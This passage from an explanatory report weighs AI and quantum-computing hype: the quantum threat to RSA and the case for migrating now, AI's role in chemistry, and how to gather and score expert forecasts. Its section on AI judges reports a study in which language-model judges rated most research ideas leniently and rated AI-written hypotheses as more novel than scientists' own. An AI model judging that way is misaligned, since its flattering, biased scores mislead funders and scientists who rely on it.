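Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed for the attack fell by a factor of 20, but the qubit-days fell by only about a quarter. Most of the reduction in qubits came from running a smaller machine for longer. This is still progress for an attacker, who can wait five days more easily than build 19 million extra qubits.

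The lowest figures depend on hardware that may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by researchers at Google, notes that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and considers a simpler grid more feasible. It also estimates that half a million qubits on such a grid could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind many cryptocurrencies. The cat-qubit figure is based on the assumption that one of the two main kinds of error never happens, and rises to about 45,000 without it.

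None of these machines exists. A headline like *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) gives the running time on a future machine, but a hurried reader could think the encryption will be broken three days from now.

### Why the number of qubits misleads

The largest general-purpose chip that Kshetrimayum and colleagues listed in March 2026 was IBM's Condor, with 1,121 qubits. A million-qubit machine would have about 890 times as many qubits as Condor and about 9,500 times as many as Google's Willow, the 105-qubit chip that ran Quantum Echoes. It would have about 200 times as many as D-Wave's machine, which has more than 5,000, but that machine is an annealer, a special-purpose device that can't run Shor's algorithm.

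Dividing the cat-qubit estimate by Condor's size gives a factor of only 20. That comparison is meaningless, because Condor doesn't use cat qubits.

The error rate of physical qubits matters as much as their number. By the rule of thumb above, a logical qubit with an error rate of 1 in 10¹⁵ takes 1,457 physical qubits if each has an error rate of 0.1%. At 0.5%, it takes 17,297, or 12 times as many. Cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would therefore bring a laboratory much closer to breaking RSA than doubling the number of qubits on its chip.

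Speed and manufacturing matter too. *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that a million fast superconducting qubits could factor RSA-2048 in eight hours, while a million trapped ions, whose error checks are slower, could need almost three months even with a tenth of the error rate. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes a perfect grid, but real chips have some defective qubits. A better measure of progress is the number of logical qubits a machine can run at once and how many operations they complete before an error.

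### Where AI helps and where it competes

Error correction needs a decoder, a program that works out from the failed checks which errors probably occurred. Neural networks can learn to do this from examples. In 2024, on data from Google's Sycamore quantum processor, Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate earlier decoder and 30% fewer than a faster standard one. That version was too slow to correct errors on a superconducting chip in real time.

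AI also helps design the calculations. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to find factoring circuits that need fewer Toffolis, the three-qubit operations that account for much of the running time. A 2019 design needed 2.7 billion. AI may therefore bring forward the date when quantum computers can break encryption.

AI has improved classical factoring as well. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to set a record by factoring RSA-896. But by the standard formula for the best known classical method, factoring RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work.

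In chemistry, AI is more of a competitor to quantum computing. Chemists need accurate energies because an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, a small fraction of the strength of a chemical bond, changes the predicted speed of a reaction tenfold at room temperature. Exact calculations quickly become impossible as molecules grow, which is the usual argument for using quantum computers. But AI models can learn from approximate calculations and then predict energies thousands of times faster. In 2025 Meta and its partners released a dataset of more than 100 million such calculations, and Microsoft introduced Skala, a neural network that improves the standard approximation itself.

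AI models of molecules are only as accurate as the calculations or measurements they learn from. They are least reliable for molecules whose electrons interact so strongly that the usual approximations fail, such as the cluster of iron and molybdenum that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A quantum computer could be valuable for these molecules, and its results could also be used to train AI. But the more molecules AI handles well, the less reason there is to buy a quantum computer. Drug companies would gain even less, since better calculations do not shorten clinical trials.

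Combining quantum computing with machine learning has been disappointing so far. In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld, of the quantum computing company Xanadu, compared 12 popular quantum machine-learning models with ordinary ones on 160 small datasets. The ordinary models did better overall, without special tuning. Removing entanglement, the quantum link between qubits, often left the quantum models as accurate or improved them, so the quantum part probably contributed little. The datasets were small enough to simulate, so larger machines might do better. But Kammerlander and colleagues warn that loading a large ordinary dataset into a quantum computer can take so long that the advantage disappears.

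### Why to replace encryption before the machine exists

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists. Suppose a hospital sends records in 2027 that must stay private for 20 years. It estimates a 15% chance that an attacker will record and decrypt them by 2047, which would cause $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $7.5 million, so replacing the encryption for $2 million is worthwhile even though the attack probably won't happen.

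Encryption designed to resist quantum computers runs on ordinary ones. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first standards for it in August 2024. That November, NIST proposed discouraging the use of RSA-2048 after 2030 and banning RSA from its standards after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to plan the change by 2028, complete the most urgent parts by 2031 and finish by 2035. These dates allow for the years that large organisations need to find and replace old encryption, and are not forecasts of when a quantum computer will break RSA. Even a hospital that meets the 2035 deadline will have exposed any records it sent with RSA before then.

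As of December 2026, the verdict depends on the audience more than for any of the AI technologies:

| Level | Claim | Audience and date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A newly announced quantum advantage will survive classical challenges | Readers of company announcements, 2028 | Overhyped |
| Usefulness | Chemists get better answers than from AI and classical methods | Investors in drugs and materials, 2030 | Overhyped |
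| Usefulness | Quantum computers improve ordinary machine learning | Business customers, 2030 | Overhyped |
| Impact | Quantum simulation leads to important new materials or drugs | General public, 2045 | Too uncertain to call |
| Impact | Somebody can read encrypted data recorded today | Organisations with long-lived secrets and no plan to replace RSA, 2045 | Underhyped |

Rodriques's verdict is right for an investor who expects quantum chemistry to pay off by 2030, but a hospital's head of security should not rely on it. The verdict on chemistry should change if a quantum computer correctly predicts a property of a useful molecule before anyone measures it, the best AI and classical methods get that property wrong, and nobody matches the prediction on a classical computer within two years.

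## Using and scoring expert judgement

An assessor can test a claim of quantum advantage by trying to match the result on ordinary computers, but nobody can yet test a forecast of what quantum chemistry will have achieved by 2045. Assessing such forecasts depends on expert judgement. Experts know different things, and some of them stand to gain from a particular answer.

### What different judges know

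People who build a technology see results that nobody else has seen. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. That June, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on a forecasting survey, cites both statements. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve it but missed the date by only about two months. The institute's president surely understood the problems better than Hassabis did, but had probably seen less of the unreleased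 AI.

Builders also have something to sell. An OpenAI executive's false claim about ten Erdős problems came nine months after Hassabis's statement, and an outsider could not easily have told which of the two to believe. Builders are easier to believe when they play down their own product. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2, said on Google DeepMind's podcast that a protein structure costs about $100,000 and a drug about a billion dollars. By those figures, getting one structure for free saves a ten-thousandth of the cost of a drug.

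Scientists who work in a field know which steps are slow. Rodriques ran a biotechnology laboratory before he founded FutureHouse, and he told Hard Fork that AI had changed the lives of working scientists surprisingly little by the end of 2025. He expected most biologists to adopt new methods slowly, because they don't want to disturb an experiment that works. Someone who knew only how good the models were would probably not have expected such slow adoption.

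Good forecasters know how to find base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accuracy. Most of the superforecasters in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record is mostly in geopolitics, so it doesn't show that they can forecast science equally well.

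Even a base rate requires judgement. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes, which implies about an 18% chance of another solution in the next five. But the problems are older than the prizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland puts their average age at roughly 100 years. One solution in 700 problem-years implies about a 4% chance that at least one of the six remaining problems will be solved in five years. Neither figure allows for a new tool that makes the problems easier, and in 2026 that omission mattered more than the choice of base rate.

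### Rodriques's six verdicts after a year

| Technology | Verdict, December 2025 | Assessment, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual cells | Overhyped | Held |
| Quantum computing | Overhyped | Held for investors in chemistry, wrong for organisations with long-lived secrets |
| Vibe proving | Overhyped, if forced to choose | Wrong about its usefulness to mathematicians, still open about its effects elsewhere |
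| Laboratory robots | Appropriately hyped | Too vague to score, because "transformative" had no date |
| AlphaFold 3 | Underhyped, with hesitation | Too vague to score, because he didn't say which effects he expected or when |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Overhyped | Too vague to score, because he named neither a device nor a date |

Rodriques did best on virtual cells, which are close to his own work, and worst on mathematics, which is outside his field. One would expect that pattern, but six verdicts are far too few to establish it. He was also an outsider on quantum computing, despite his physics degree, and he gave no reason for his verdict, so it may have been a good judgement or a safe guess.

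He was wrong about mathematics even though he had just explained why AI would improve quickly there. He said AI companies like mathematics because anyone can tell whether a proof is right and there is an endless supply of things to prove. He doubted only that the proofs would be useful. A mathematician who had spent months formalizing a paper in Lean might have told him how useful a faster method would be.

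Rodriques has a conflict of interest from selling an AI research agent, but it probably did little damage because none of the six technologies is a research agent. The conflict matters more for laboratory robots than for the others, since a laboratory that can test more hypotheses has more reason to buy a system that generates them.

Rodriques forecast that AI agents might generate most of the good scientific hypotheses by 2027, but gave no way to measure this. One way would be to collect a random sample of hypotheses that laboratories tested that year, have scientists rate them without knowing where they came from, and count how many of the good ones came from agents.

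### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize Problem

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to replace vague verdicts with probabilities and dates. From 18 August to 15 September 2025, LEAP surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Mathematicians and drug developers had no category of their own, although some written comments came from people with those backgrounds.

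LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by three dates.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of the experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 80% |

The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. For 2030, the median superforecaster said 20.5% and the median expert 20.4%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution a week short of a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

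The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects to score 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 by saying so. If they say 40% to attract attention, they expect 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20, which is worse because lower scores are better.

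The survey's terms don't yet allow scoring the median expert's 2030 forecast at 0.64. They require a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found a solution, or that people did so with substantial help from AI. Without such a report, the answer is no. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

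Mayland read these terms together with the Clay Mathematics Institute's own rules. The institute considers a solution only if it appeared in an approved outlet at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. On that reading, a proof had to be in print by the end of 2025 to count for 2027, so he lowered his estimate to 2% for 2027 but raised it to 40% for 2030.

A more lenient judge could reach the opposite conclusion, because LEAP's terms mention a report from Clay but not the award of a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but adds that the "required state of rigorous human understanding" has not yet been reached and that the evaluation will not be rushed.

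| Forecast for 2027 | Score if Clay's full rules apply (outcome: no) | Score if a statement is enough (outcome: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

Mayland would therefore score either nearly perfectly or nearly as badly as possible, depending on how the organisers interpret one sentence. The 2030 forecast has the same problem. Clay awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, more than seven years after the proof was published. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027 and Clay takes as long again, the award will come in 2034. On the strict reading, the median expert would then get an excellent score of 0.04 for 2030 for doubting something that AI did in 2026.

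The question's detailed terms also make it hard to say how far the experts underestimated AI. Some of those who said 20% may have been forecasting how slowly Clay works, but others clearly doubted the technology. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics at all, and several participants thought it would take an entirely new kind of AI.

Forecasts elsewhere suggest that the doubt was widespread. In late 2025, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one. On a related Metaculus question, 21 forecasters expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis around December 2059. That forecast was off by 33 years, which a two-year waiting period cannot explain.

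### Forecasts of papers and drugs

LEAP's other science questions show how much the choice of measure matters. The experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to be "AI-engaged" by 2030, up from about 3% in 2022. A paper counts if its abstract contains a term related to AI, so a paper warning doctors not to trust AI would count. The forecast is about how much scientists will write about AI, and is weak evidence of whether their work will be better.

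The drug question comes much closer to measuring impact. LEAP asked what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI.

| Year | Median expert | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | Similar |
| 2030 | 5% | Similar |
| 2040 | 25% | Public 15%, superforecasters 45% |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about 2040, which was unusual for this panel. Some participants argued that AI would be a standard tool by then, so nearly every new drug would count. If so, the share of sales could be high without any increase in the number of drugs, and a funder who wants to know whether patients benefit would need to ask a different question.

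The forecasts for the earlier dates look high. A drug counts only if its development depended on AI methods from after 2022, and LEAP told participants that drugs take 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to approval, so a typical drug discovered with those methods would be approved in the mid-2030s. But at least one expert assumed that older machine learning would count, and another participant asked whether long-established statistical methods did, so the median combines answers to different questions.

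### Do experts always expect too little?

After misses like the one on the Riemann hypothesis, some people argue that experts always underestimate exponential technologies, which improve by a similar percentage every year. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, faced this argument in June 2026. If it were true, an assessor could dismiss any cautious expert without considering their reasons.

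The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and reviewed the results three years later. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so the forecasts get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year the AI experts had adjusted, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

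These results are not fully independent. The Olympiad, MATH and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics, and the same improvements in language models probably explain much of the progress on all of them, so a forecaster who did not foresee those improvements would be wrong about all three.

Experts also sometimes expect too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton knew how fast image recognition was improving, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital also needs approved software and someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

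Larger surveys provide weaker evidence in the same direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared AI researchers' forecasts over several years. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected AI to master 15 of 18 tasks from a 2016 survey later than the 2016 group had expected. The comparison doesn't show whether the 2016 group was too optimistic or the later groups were too pessimistic, but the 2016 forecasts were at least not as pessimistic as they could have been.

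"Always" is therefore wrong, but there is good support for the narrower claim that experts have recently expected too little of AI on tasks a computer can score. This doesn't extend to every claim about impact. If the speed of AI drug design doubled every year for ten years, design would become 1,024 times faster, but a three-year trial would still take three years. A biologist who doubts that cures will arrive soon may be thinking of how long trials take.

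The argument is also more useful when the assessor can use past results to work out how much to correct the experts' forecasts. Without a count of those results, the assessor is only choosing examples that fit the argument. Suppose a group of experts gave a 20% chance to each of 50 separate events of the same kind, and 20 of the events happened. An assessor could reasonably treat the group's next 20% forecast as about 40%.

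### What surveys of expectations measure

An assessor also needs surveys to measure what people expect, which is the other side of the expectation gap. In the October 2026 survey by Sacher and colleagues, 91% of Anthropic's responding staff but 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of people, not probability forecasts, so they can't go into the Brier formula. An employee who is 55% sure counts the same as one who is 99% sure, so the 91% could be confident or could think it only slightly more likely than not.

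The figures also don't show who is right. Anthropic's staff know about unreleased models, but they chose to work there and gain if investors share their view. It makes sense to treat their answer as a sign that the company's internal results are encouraging, and then look for evidence that outsiders can check.

Expectations can also change within weeks. Three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and therefore also before the Riemann proof. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and those who reported a lower chance of staying may not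 leave. But if many do leave, AI will have affected mathematics even if no engineer ever uses an AI-generated proof.

Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart.

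The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Participants who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. An assessor who needs a single forecast should ask half the participants each way, and be suspicious of a verdict that depends on which half answered.

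The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs. The milestone is also very demanding. AI could transform most of science and still miss it by falling short in a single occupation, so the dates are not forecasts of when AI will start to matter to a laboratory.

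### Using AI as a judge

Asking an AI model is much cheaper than assembling a panel. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge research ideas. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in scientists' own recent papers, then asked the scientists to rate the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on qualities such as novelty and the probability of being true. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

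Three AI judges then rated hypotheses using the same instructions. Their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI ratings therefore accounted for at most about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The main problem was that the AI judges placed almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly.

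The AI judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave these an average novelty score of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the scientists' own hypotheses. The scientists' ratings did not support that preference. A funder who used such a model to screen grant applications could end up rewarding applicants for having an AI write their ideas.

The models did a little better when they compared two ideas directly than when they rated them one at a time. In these comparisons, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but their answers could change when the same question was worded differently. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, predicting those ratings more reliably than reviewers agreed with each other. AI can learn to imitate scientists' taste, but it may learn their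 biases too. The scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI-generated idea, however good they thought it was.

The AI judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may be more critical. AI already forecasts events well. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on a benchmark of questions with definite outcomes. Developers can improve such a system by checking its forecasts against what happened, but nobody can quickly check a judgement about how promising a research idea is.

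A chatbot can help an assessor by finding base rates, looking for gaps in a question's terms, and giving a probability that somebody will later score. The assessor should not ask it whether a technology is promising, because it will probably answer with a mild yes. Ten runs of the same model should count as one judge, since they share the same training and probably the same mistakes.

### A procedure for collecting judgements

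1. Write separate questions on capability, usefulness and impact. For each, state the date, who decides the outcome, and what happens if that person or body says nothing.
2. Choose at least one builder, one scientist who would use the technology, and one forecaster with a scored record. Write down what each of them gains or loses from the answer.
3. Collect a probability and a short reason for every question before the judges talk to each other, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't set everyone else's number.
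4. Take the median, and publish the lowest and highest answers with it.
5. Set a review date, and score every judge and the median on it.

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to pay for laboratory robots. To judge capability, it asks whether robots will match at least 40 of 50 randomly chosen published procedures by the end of 2028. To judge usefulness, it asks whether most of 20 laboratories that receive robots will spend fewer staff hours per confirmed result by the same date. To judge impact, it asks whether by 2035 regulators will have approved at least three drugs that robotic laboratories brought to human trials at least a year sooner than usual. The answers below are invented.

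| Judge | Interest | Capability | Usefulness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a robot company | Owns shares in it | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Chemist | Uses the company's robots for free | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Economist | None | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Biologist | None | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Superforecaster | Paid for accuracy | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Median | | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Mean | | 40% | 28% | 14% |

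The engineer's estimate alone pulls the mean for impact up to 14%, but the median stays at 8%. Leaving the engineer out would lower the median only to 6.5%, so the foundation doesn't have to decide whether the engineer is biased. The median also did better in real forecasts. According to *AIA Forecaster*, the median of a group of superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.1110, slightly better than 0.1123 for their mean. The difference was larger for the general public, 0.1450 compared with 0.1586, probably because more of them gave extreme answers.

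A drawback of the median is that it also limits the influence of an insider who is right. A LEAP participant who took Hassabis seriously and said 90% would have moved the median no more than one who said 21%. The foundation should therefore ask the engineer what the 70% is based on. If the company has already matched 15 of 20 procedures in unpublished tests, the other judges should see the data and answer again. The foundation should keep both sets of answers to see how much the new evidence changed them.

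Asking separate questions also prevents a good demonstration from deciding every answer. A foundation that asked only whether robots were "overhyped" might have got a yes from the biologist and a no from the engineer, without learning where they disagree. Here they are 40 points apart on capability, a disagreement that a test could settle by 2028. If the test supports the engineer, the biologist's low figures for usefulness and impact may need revising too.

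A single result is weak evidence of who judges well, so an assessor who drops a judge after one bad miss is mostly responding to chance. If each event in a long series of independent events has a true chance of 20%, a forecaster who always says 20% is better than one who always says 40%, but will still get the worse score on about one event in five. The better forecaster's lead takes about 64 events to become twice as large as the typical effect of luck.

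It helps to include questions that end soon, so that the judges can be scored early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of which kinds of forecasters do best. The foundation could ask its five judges for 20 such forecasts a year, such as the error rate of a particular robot or the results of the next Virtual Cell Challenge. After three or four years it would have enough scores to give the better judges more weight. People who forecast well over one year may not do so over many years, so the extra weight should be small for the question about 2035.
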